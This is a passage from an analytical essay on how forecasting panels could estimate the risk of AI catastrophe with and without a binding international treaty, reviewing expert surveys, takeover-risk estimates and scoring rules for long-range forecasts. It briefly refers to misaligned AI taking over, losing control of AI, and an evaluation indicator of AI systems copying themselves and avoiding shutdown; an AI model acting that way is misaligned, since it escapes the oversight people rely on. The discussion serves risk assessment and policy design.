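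If these medians were one person's forecasts, they would imply a hazard of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 after rapid progress and about 0.05% after slow progress, with both falling by about half after 2050. The illustrative hazards of 0.3% without a treaty and 0.05% with one are therefore fairly close to what this panel considers plausible. But the median at each date may come from a different expert, and slow progress is not the same as a treaty.

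The estimates for slow progress may be too low for a world with a treaty. If progress is slow because nobody knows how to build more capable AI, a country that secretly tried would probably fail too. Under a treaty, developers may know exactly how to build such systems but be forbidden to, so one that cheats could become dangerous within months.

These estimates could also be too high. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, and progress could still speed up in 2031. The 2% by 2100 includes that possibility, but a lasting treaty would keep restricting development.

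The forecasts are also conditional. A panellist who is told that progress was slow learns something about the technology, perhaps that current methods have reached their limits, and she might lower her estimate of the danger for decades to come. She would learn nothing about the technology from a treaty imposed by coin toss.

The rapid-progress case also differs from the no-treaty case. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity, so their forecasts already allow for a government response, which might include a treaty. The median expert gave a 75% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2034.

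As a rough illustration, suppose that progress has a 25% chance of being rapid without a treaty, and that a treaty would turn four-fifths of those rapid futures into slow ones and change nothing else. The treaty would then reduce the risk by 0.25 × 0.8 × 4, or 0.8 percentage points, by 2050, and by 1.6 points by 2100. A government that took the whole difference between the columns as the treaty's benefit would overstate it fivefold, because progress would probably not have been rapid even without the treaty.

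LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, leaving 4.7% for other causes. With rapid progress, AI's 67% share of the 15% leaves about 5%. This calculation combines medians that may come from different experts, but it gives no sign that experts expect rapid AI progress to make other catastrophes much less likely. That matters for the objection that a treaty would delay technology needed to prevent them.

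Experts also forecast harms other than deaths from rapid progress. The median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The group expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $70 billion after rapid progress and $46 billion after slow progress.

The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. It included no question about catastrophes or treaties, but it is relevant to which benefits a treaty would give up by slowing AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy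 in 2100 would be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

The catastrophe forecasts imply more expected deaths than rapid progress would prevent from these three diseases. If the difference in deaths from the diseases grew steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, rapid progress would save about 11.5 million people. But it would also add four percentage points to the chance of losing at least 800 million, an expected loss of at least 32 million. This comparison leaves out every other benefit of AI, and ten more years of life for most of the world's people could easily reverse it. A treaty panel should ask about benefits in the same two cases as the risks.

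### Precautions at a given level of AI

Governments can choose what precautions to take, though not whether AI progress will be technically easy. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge 24 AI risks over the five years to September 2030 under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no further measures against AI risk, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

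Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every risk they knew about. The published probability of a catastrophic outcome is the average number of points the experts put on the top level. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability above 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks were above 10%, and all 24 remained at 5% or more.

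| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The two other risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

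For four of the five risks in the table, mitigations lowered the estimated probability by a similar proportion, between 39% and 47%. The same policies would not normally affect very different risks so similarly. The experts may have had no particular measures in mind and simply taken about two-fifths off their first answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that their design can't show why some reductions were larger than others. Those risks might be easier to address, work on them might already have begun, or their higher probabilities might only have had more room to fall.

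The estimate for competition fell the furthest, and the purpose of a treaty is to end an AI race. Some experts may have counted an international agreement among the mitigations, so the drop doesn't show that the race can be ended without a treaty. The researchers kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts on figures such as a share of GDP, and they concede that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also did not ask which policies would work. One of the researchers, Peter Slattery, told MIT Sloan that "laws, treaties, and other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary", but that is his own view, and the experts gave no forecast about it.

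The overall level of these probabilities is hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50.

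Part of the gap must come from the Delphi study's use of means instead of medians and from its scale, which includes intangible harms that LEAP's question leaves out. The choice of experts probably matters too. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, who rated only the risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they may be more worried than other experts and worse at estimating probabilities than practised forecasters. The team also cautions against inferring from the 18 figures that at least one catastrophe is very likely. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85%, but catastrophes caused by the same technology are likely to be correlated.

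A study of biological weapons was much more specific about the precautions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their forecasts for different assumptions about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert's answers were:

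| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would keep their most capable models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

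This design has an advantage over LEAP's because the second and third rows assume the same AI capability and differ only in the precautions. A forecaster therefore can't attribute the difference between them to faster or slower progress. The safeguards cut the estimated risk by about two-thirds, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the new capability had added. They also resemble an international agreement in that the screening rule has to apply in several large economies at once.

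These safeguards differ greatly from the draft AI treaty, though. Apart from the ban on releasing the most capable models openly, they leave developers free to build what they like. The harm is also thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe at the 10% threshold. Few of these epidemics would approach that threshold, and the safeguards might be less effective against an attacker skilled enough to kill hundreds of millions of people.

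The biological study also shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by early 2026. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to tests that the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

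The 0.3% figure therefore no longer applied, but 1.5% might not have been right either. Experts asked to imagine such a result in 2026 may have taken it as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general and added some risk for its other abilities. A treaty panel that updates its forecasts after each major AI release should ask again about the risk both with and without the treaty, because news that raises the no-treaty risk may also change what the treaty can still prevent.

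### Cooperation between governments

Two people who work on AI risk have published estimates of what international cooperation would achieve. Both expect it to make an enormous difference. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders five possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent misaligned AI from taking over:

| Plan | What happens | Greenblatt's takeover risk |
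|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability | 7% |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | between A and E |
| C | A leading company uses its lead of two to nine months | between A and E |
| D | A small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power | between A and E |
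| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | 75% |

The first and last rows differ by 68 percentage points, the largest difference in any of these comparisons. Plan A includes heavy investment in safety as well as a treaty, while Plan E includes almost no safety investment, so the difference does not estimate the effect of a treaty alone. For a government that would otherwise carry out Plan B, the benefit of Plan A would be the smaller difference between those two plans. If a government signed a treaty but spent nothing on safety, the risk might not fall to Plan A's 7%.

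The political will that defines the plans is also a confounder, because countries that cooperate closely for ten years are probably well governed and on fairly good terms. A government using the 10% threshold would also have to multiply Greenblatt's figures by the chance that a takeover kills that many people.

Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D and the people inside AI companies, rather than on an agreement. That is consistent with his estimates if he thinks Plan A is unlikely, since someone choosing what to work on has to consider the chance of success as well as the benefit. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty is in a different position, because its signature may determine whether the treaty happens.

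Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate concerns the AI Futures Project's US–China agreement, also called Plan A. The agreement would slow software progress, require developers to publish the research they do in frontier training centres, and let companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI. AI progress would pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the top human experts. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040, or later if researchers had not yet learned to control it.

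Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours. With companies and countries racing as they are now, he thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI. The two estimates suggest that Plan A would reduce the risk by at least 35 percentage points, but only if losing control and total catastrophe are the same event. If some futures in which people lose control turn out tolerably, the reduction is smaller.

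A forecaster's answer also depends on whether he takes "with Plan A" to include futures in which the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired. The group put the chance of that at 48%. Suppose the risk returns to 50% in those futures. If the 15% applies only to a deal that holds, a government starting Plan A would face a risk of 0.52 × 15% + 0.48 × 50%, or about 32%, which is 18 points below the 50% risk without the plan. If the 15% already allows for collapse, the reduction is 35 points.

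Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%. Because this chance is low, the group's overall forecast of AI risk would differ little from its forecast without an agreement. Consistent with this, Kokotajlo's overall view is that researchers will not solve the problem of controlling AI in time.

Both men's figures deserve less weight than a panel's because each is one person's judgment. Kokotajlo also helped write the plan he is assessing, although someone trying to promote it would be unlikely to choose 15%. The figures are most useful for showing that someone can be extremely worried about AI, expect an agreement to help a great deal, and still see substantial danger with one.

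A much larger group has forecast some effects of a treaty, but not its effect on the risk of catastrophe. Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign-policy experts how various events would affect the concentration of AI capabilities and the coherence of AI governance in 2035, and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 70% thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent. 43% expected one to concentrate the most advanced AI in fewer hands, perhaps because they were thinking of arms control agreements that limited the number of nuclear powers.

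The first answer is nearly true by definition, since a treaty binds countries to common rules. The sizeable minority who did not expect it to help is more interesting. The second answer could mean either lower or higher risk. Inspectors can watch three developers more easily than thirty, but whoever controls those three would have more power, and fewer others could stop them. The council did not ask which effect would be larger. Its respondents were also a narrow group, with 84% based in North America and 41% of those who gave their age at least 65.

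In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists for a two-day workshop on which policies would do most to reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. On average, five or six people answered each question. To compare the effects of policies on AI hardware, participants forecast whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median forecasts for the two cases were 51% and 68%. This question can be checked within a few years, unlike one about extinction, but the organisers acknowledged that hardware policy affects more than the number of developers.

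One of the workshop's scenarios included a treaty. In it, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads governments to favour a pause. The United States then leads the world towards a ban on training runs above about 10^28 FLOP, and China complies in return for access to the chip supply chain. That limit is 10,000 times as high as the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so forecasts about the two treaties would mean very different things. The blackmail that prompts the treaty is also evidence of danger.

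### The comparisons side by side

The table gives one result from each study and, in the last column, how its authors set up the condition.

| Source | Harm or outcome | Horizon | Comparison | Panel | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2050 (also 2030 and 2100) | Slow progress 1%, rapid progress 5% | AI experts, median | Conditional on AI progress up to 2030 |
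| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | Five years to September 2030 | Pragmatic mitigations 12%, business as usual 21.5% | AI risk specialists, mean | Assumed scenarios, with no reason given for the mitigations |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biological risk | An epidemic caused by people kills more than 100,000 | The year 2028 | With safeguards 0.4%, without 1.25% | 46 biology and biosecurity experts, median | Conditional, with AI capability held fixed |
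| Greenblatt | Misaligned AI takes over | Not fixed | Strong cooperation 7%, almost no effort 75% | One researcher | Conditional on the plan |
| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | Total catastrophe with the deal, loss of control without it | Not fixed | Plan A about 15%, race more than 50% | One researcher | Conditional on the plan |
| Brandt and Segal | More coherent governance | 2035 | More than 70% expect a binding treaty to increase it | Foreign-policy experts, share of respondents | Interventional in form, asking what a treaty would lead to |

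The difference in risk between restricted and unrestricted futures ranges from 0.85 percentage points in the biological study to 68 in Greenblatt's estimates, a factor of 80. The proportional differences are much closer together. Risk in the more restricted future is lower by 44% in the Delphi row, 68% in the biological study, 80% in LEAP, 91% in Greenblatt's estimates and at least 70% in Kokotajlo's.

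The agreement between the studies is too weak a reason for a government to take its own estimate of the no-treaty risk and assume that a treaty would remove about two-thirds of it. Each study compares a bad case with a good one that its authors chose, and nobody, except perhaps Kokotajlo, allowed for the treaty being late, badly enforced or short-lived. In the year-by-year model, a treaty that removed five-sixths of the hazard while it lasted reduced the fifty-year risk by only about a third, because it usually collapsed.

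None of these panels has asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe with and without a binding treaty that restricts development. LEAP's experts have forecast catastrophe over long horizons, but their forecasts depend on the speed of AI progress rather than on whether there is a treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations asked about a binding treaty, but not about catastrophe. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo relate the risk of disaster to cooperation, but neither is a panel, and neither defines disaster by a minimum number of deaths.

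LEAP could close most of the gap with little extra work. It already asks its members to estimate both AI-only and all-cause risks in paired scenarios, so it could replace the slow-progress and rapid-progress scenarios with the two treaty cases in the model questions. It would also need to add treaty and verification specialists.

AI systems could also answer the question within minutes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but he lists whether they can make conditional forecasts as the first open problem. A treaty question requires a conditional forecast about a hypothetical intervention over fifty years. For now, an AI forecaster's probabilities with and without a treaty would be useful mainly for the arguments they give the human members to examine.

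## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked in time

A panel could put the model questions to its members next month, but nobody could score the last answers until the end of 2077. Many members will be dead by then, as they all know. The organisers therefore need another way to make members work hard and report what they believe, and the government needs other evidence of whose forecasts to trust.

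### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a grade or a payment. It is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Let f be the reported probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two best-known rules are

Brier penalty = (f − y)²

logarithmic score = ln f if the event happens, and ln(1 − f) if it doesn't.

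Forecasters want a low Brier penalty and a high logarithmic score. Take a member who believes that the risk of catastrophe is 14%:

| What she reports | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1285 | −0.464 |
| 14% | 0.1204 | −0.405 |
| 30% | 0.1460 | −0.475 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 14% does best under both rules by reporting 14%. If p is her belief and f is her report, her expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². She controls only the second term, which is zero when her report matches her belief.

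Some scoring rules look sensible but aren't proper. If the organisers fined her the absolute difference between f and y, her expected fine would be 0.14 × (1 − f) + 0.86 × f, or 0.14 + 0.72f, which is lowest when she reports a risk of zero.

### Why the usual rewards fail

Suppose a panel promises each member $1,000 multiplied by one minus her Brier penalty, payable at the end of 2077. A member who believes the probability is 14% but reports 5% loses $8.10 on average compared with reporting 14%. At 4% interest, $8.10 in fifty years is worth about $1.14 today, which is too small an incentive for anyone to read a draft treaty.

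Even in 2077, a single outcome would be weak evidence of who forecast well. If one member gave a risk of 3%, another gave 14% and no catastrophe happened, the first would have given that outcome a 97% chance and the second 86%, so the outcome would favour the first by a ratio of only 1.13 to 1.

Only one of the two cases will happen, too. If governments sign the treaty, nobody will learn what would have happened without it. A member who wrote 90% for the no-treaty case without much thought can't be scored any differently from one who spent a month on it. The difference between a member's treaty and no-treaty forecasts can never be scored, because only one of them can be compared with what happened.

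Finally, nobody collects a prize after an extinction. A forecaster who gets paid only in futures where humanity survives does best to put the risk of extinction at zero. A catastrophe at the 10% threshold could leave most people alive, but it might not leave a working bank or a panel. If a member believes the risk is p and expects to be paid in only a share s of the futures with a catastrophe, her best report under the Brier rule is

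f = ps / (ps + 1 − p).

If a forecaster believes the probability of catastrophe is 14% and has an even chance of being paid after one, she should report 7.5%. If the chance of payment is one in ten, she should report 1.6%.

### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can pay forecasters within weeks if they grade forecasts against other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each member's prize depends on how close her forecast comes to the other team's median. She can't see the other team's answers, so her best guess at their median is what careful people would conclude from the evidence, and she has to study the evidence to work that out. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural one for everyone to converge on.

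Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters could also agree on an answer that isn't their best estimate. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero, take 100 million from a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious work. In each case all three win, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to match her. The method therefore depends on recruiting people who care about their reputations. It also assumes that people who work hard will reach similar answers, but the experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, did not.

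Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly split them into three groups. Prizes went to the most accurate forecasters by Brier score in the first group, to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's in the second, and to lottery winners in the third.

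The median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery (lower is better). On a measure that also covered how well people stated their uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring but still better than the lottery.

This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match skilled forecasters as to match the truth. However, the superforecasters they had to match were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that resolved within four weeks. In a fifty-year forecast, each team would be trying to match the other rather than an outcome that anyone could check in time.

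The Covid-19 policy test came closer to those conditions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of the disease that year, then how many would die under each of 11 policies and two combinations of them. As in the model questions, they had to assume that each policy began at once with everything else equal. The two teams ranked the 13 options similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The forecasters thought the most effective option was a mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths.

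The two teams could agree and still be wrong, because both had read the same news and epidemiological models. Their combined median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

Nobody could check how many deaths each policy would have prevented, so Karger and colleagues compared the teams' ranking with later research. Those studies also found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings were among the less effective measures. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. The orders in the question were stricter than most real American ones, which may explain the difference. The test therefore shows that reciprocal scoring can produce a stable and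 mostly plausible ranking, but it does not show that the estimated effects were correct.

It also led some forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by an estimated average of 15%. Karger and colleagues consider this minimal, but it matters more when a government subtracts one forecast from another. A member who believes the risk is 14% without a treaty and 9.1% with one might lower the first figure by 15% and raise the second by the same proportion. She would then report 11.9% and 10.5%, and the treaty's apparent benefit would fall from 4.9 percentage points to 1.4.

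A member has a particular reason to report a forecast that differs from her own belief when she knows something the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. In a team of 12, the chance is 28%. It may be close to 100% if the evidence is a former inspector's first-hand knowledge of how a country hid its laboratories. The organisers can reduce this problem by sharing each team's evidence, but not its forecasts, with the other team.

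### When everyone already knows an answer

Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for repeating a published number. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no better way of predicting each other. Now that the Persuasion Tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can start from those and adjust them slightly, so their forecasts might converge without anyone having learned anything.

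A small change to Karger and colleagues' mathematical model shows how strong this pull could be. In the model, each forecaster does private research and wants to be close to both the truth and the average of the other forecasts. She does best by reporting what her research shows. Now suppose everyone has also seen a published estimate of 3%. One forecaster's research points to 11%, and she considers the two sources equally reliable, so her honest estimate is 7%. If she cares equally about the truth and matching the average, she should report about 5.7%. If she cares only about matching the average, she should report 3%, and so should everyone else, whatever their research shows, because the published estimate is the only evidence they can be sure the others have seen.

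A first treaty panel would have some protection against forecasters relying on an earlier panel's median, because no panel has yet published one for the with-treaty case. A second panel would have that protection only if the first kept its figures private until the second had finished.

Organisers can also ask each member for two numbers, her own belief and her prediction of the other team's median, and pay only for the prediction. A member who has studied the evidence to make her prediction has little reason to misstate her belief, even though it earns nothing. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using the same approach to test how well forecasters predict others' judgments of explanations and of options for reducing risk. That could help a treaty panel, because good arguments are useful to the government even if the probabilities are wrong.

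### What a track record can reveal

If nobody can score the long-run forecasts, a government might trust the forecasters with the best short-run records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is almost no evidence of how well someone judges very unlikely events.

They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

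So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. If the lowest probability she will report is ε, the average difference in their logarithmic scores is roughly proportional to ε². Luck has a far larger effect, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Telling the two forecasters apart therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million when ε is 0.01. Under the Brier rule, the average difference is proportional to ε³, so it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ forecasts.

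This calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical except on the rare events, so most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the number falls to about 1,000. A tournament of that size would be large but feasible, although organisers can't be certain in advance which events are that unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call this kind of overestimation undetectable.

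Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a tournament of rare events would consist of familiar ones, such as bank failures and earthquakes, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

The 1% floor could also hide a treaty's effect. A sceptic who never writes less than 1% will report 1% with or without a treaty, even if they think it would cut the risk from 0.12% to 0.06%. A forecasting tournament on rare events would at least identify members with this habit.

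Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, while one who says 1% for a one-in-a-million event loses very little. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. But they acknowledge in a note that a forecaster who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be the right probability does best to report their average, 0.37%. That is above her middle value, but a government also needs this average to calculate its expected loss.

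### Early indicators

Panels can also ask about events in the next few years that would change members' views of the next fifty. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find such events. The interviewees named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with definite outcomes. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what their extinction forecast would become if it happened and if it didn't.

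McCaslin and colleagues define a question's value of information as how much a forecaster expects its answer to change her forecast. The value is low for an event that would greatly change her forecast but almost certainly won't happen, and for a likely event that would barely change it. They report each value as a percentage of the maximum possible.

Suppose a member puts the risk of catastrophe at 14%, and an indicator has a 30% chance of happening. Her forecast would rise to 28% if it happened and fall to 8% if it didn't, which still averages 14%. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.1204 before she learns whether the indicator happened and 0.1120 afterwards. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce the penalty to zero, so by this measure the indicator is 7% as informative as knowing the outcome.

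The most informative question for the superforecasters, at 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take important powers from people by 2030, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites scored at most 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites.

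One of the popular questions, on restricting computation, scored only 0.13%. The superforecasters may have thought restrictions were unlikely or would make little difference to the risk of extinction, and a treaty panel would need to know which.

Eight forecasters are too few to settle which indicators are best, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that the method takes a lot of work. Even good indicators may leave most of a disagreement unresolved. In the adversarial collaboration between people sceptical and concerned about AI risk, one of the top indicators for 2030 would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between them. One of the strongest indicators was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that such a finding would shift their views more than theoretical arguments had. The concerned group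 would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that a very low figure is to be expected, because the two sides would probably disagree less already if one question could settle most of their disagreement. The groups also wanted different evidence, with the sceptics giving most weight to lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power, and the concerned group to progress in making AI safe.

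A treaty panel also needs indicators for the case with a treaty. Suppose a member puts the fifty-year risk of catastrophe under the treaty at 9%, and the chance that a major party refuses an inspection within five years at 20%. She would raise her risk forecast to 17% if a party refused and lower it to 7% if none did. By 2033 the organisers could score her 20% forecast and check whether she had revised her risk forecast as promised. They couldn't score the 17% or the 7%, so the link between a refused inspection and a catastrophe would remain a matter of judgment.

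### How the 2022 forecasts have turned out

The Persuasion Tournament included short-run questions partly to find out whether accurate forecasters share a particular view of long-run risk. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The institute gives these average probabilities for what happened in its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

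| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about new technology in general, which made them less accurate on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

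The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100, so a government can't use records of short-run accuracy to decide whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters on long-run risk.

The questions may not have separated good forecasters from bad ones well. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who habitually expects no change would do well on such questions and also give a low risk for 2100, without any special insight into AI.

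The four AI results favour the experts, but they count as little more than one piece of evidence, because the same unexpected advances in language models drove all four. They also concern how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill people. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

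Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing forecasters did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast of high risk may lead governments to sign a treaty that lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 14% without a treaty and 4% with one, and governments will sign only if a panel publishes an overall risk above 10%. If the panel publishes a figure above 10%, they sign and the risk falls to 4%. If it publishes 10% or less, they don't sign and the risk stays at 14%, so any single figure it publishes will be wrong.

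Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts like these, which can affect the outcomes they predict and which they call performative. They count a forecast as correct if it matches the probability of the outcome after the forecast has had its effect. A panel can avoid the dilemma above by publishing both numbers, 14% without a treaty and 4% with one, because both stay correct whatever governments do. The UN's climate panel similarly forecasts temperatures for several levels of pollution.

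Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which factors influence which, this solution is certain to work exactly when the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. When a published forecast influences governments, this requires that the forecast affect the risk of catastrophe only through the treaty decision, and that no hidden factor affect both that decision and the risk.

A treaty forecast could fail on both counts. In the earlier example, the risk with a treaty is 5% if AI progress is fast and 1% if it is slow, and each is equally likely. After an alarming report, governments sign whether progress is fast or slow, so the risk in futures with a treaty is 3%. After a reassuring report, they sign only if their own intelligence shows that progress is fast, so the risk is 5%. The correct conditional forecast therefore depends on what the panel publishes. Interventional wording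 avoids this problem because a treaty imposed by a coin toss does not depend on governments' intelligence, so the answer is 3% after either report.

The panel's report could affect the risk even without a treaty, because AI companies might read it and take more precautions. Suppose the no-treaty risk would be 14% if the panel published nothing, and companies reduce that risk by 0.4 percentage points for every percentage point in the published forecast. Publishing 14% would then lower the risk to 8.4%, while publishing 10% would lower it to 10%, making the forecast correct. The organisers should therefore tell panel members to assume that governments and companies have read the report.

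Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, it is difficult to design payments that lead someone to report it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't, in general, guarantee correct forecasts when the forecast affects the outcome. Their impossibility result is broader than Othman and Sandholm's because it doesn't restrict what that effect is.

Suppose a panel's only member believes the risk is 14% without a treaty and 4% with one, and the government will sign if she reports a reduction of at least 15 percentage points. If she reports her true beliefs, the government doesn't sign, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.1204. If she raises her no-treaty forecast to 20%, the government signs, so that forecast is never scored. Her expected penalty is then 0.0384, because an outcome with a 4% chance is easier to predict than one with a 14% chance.

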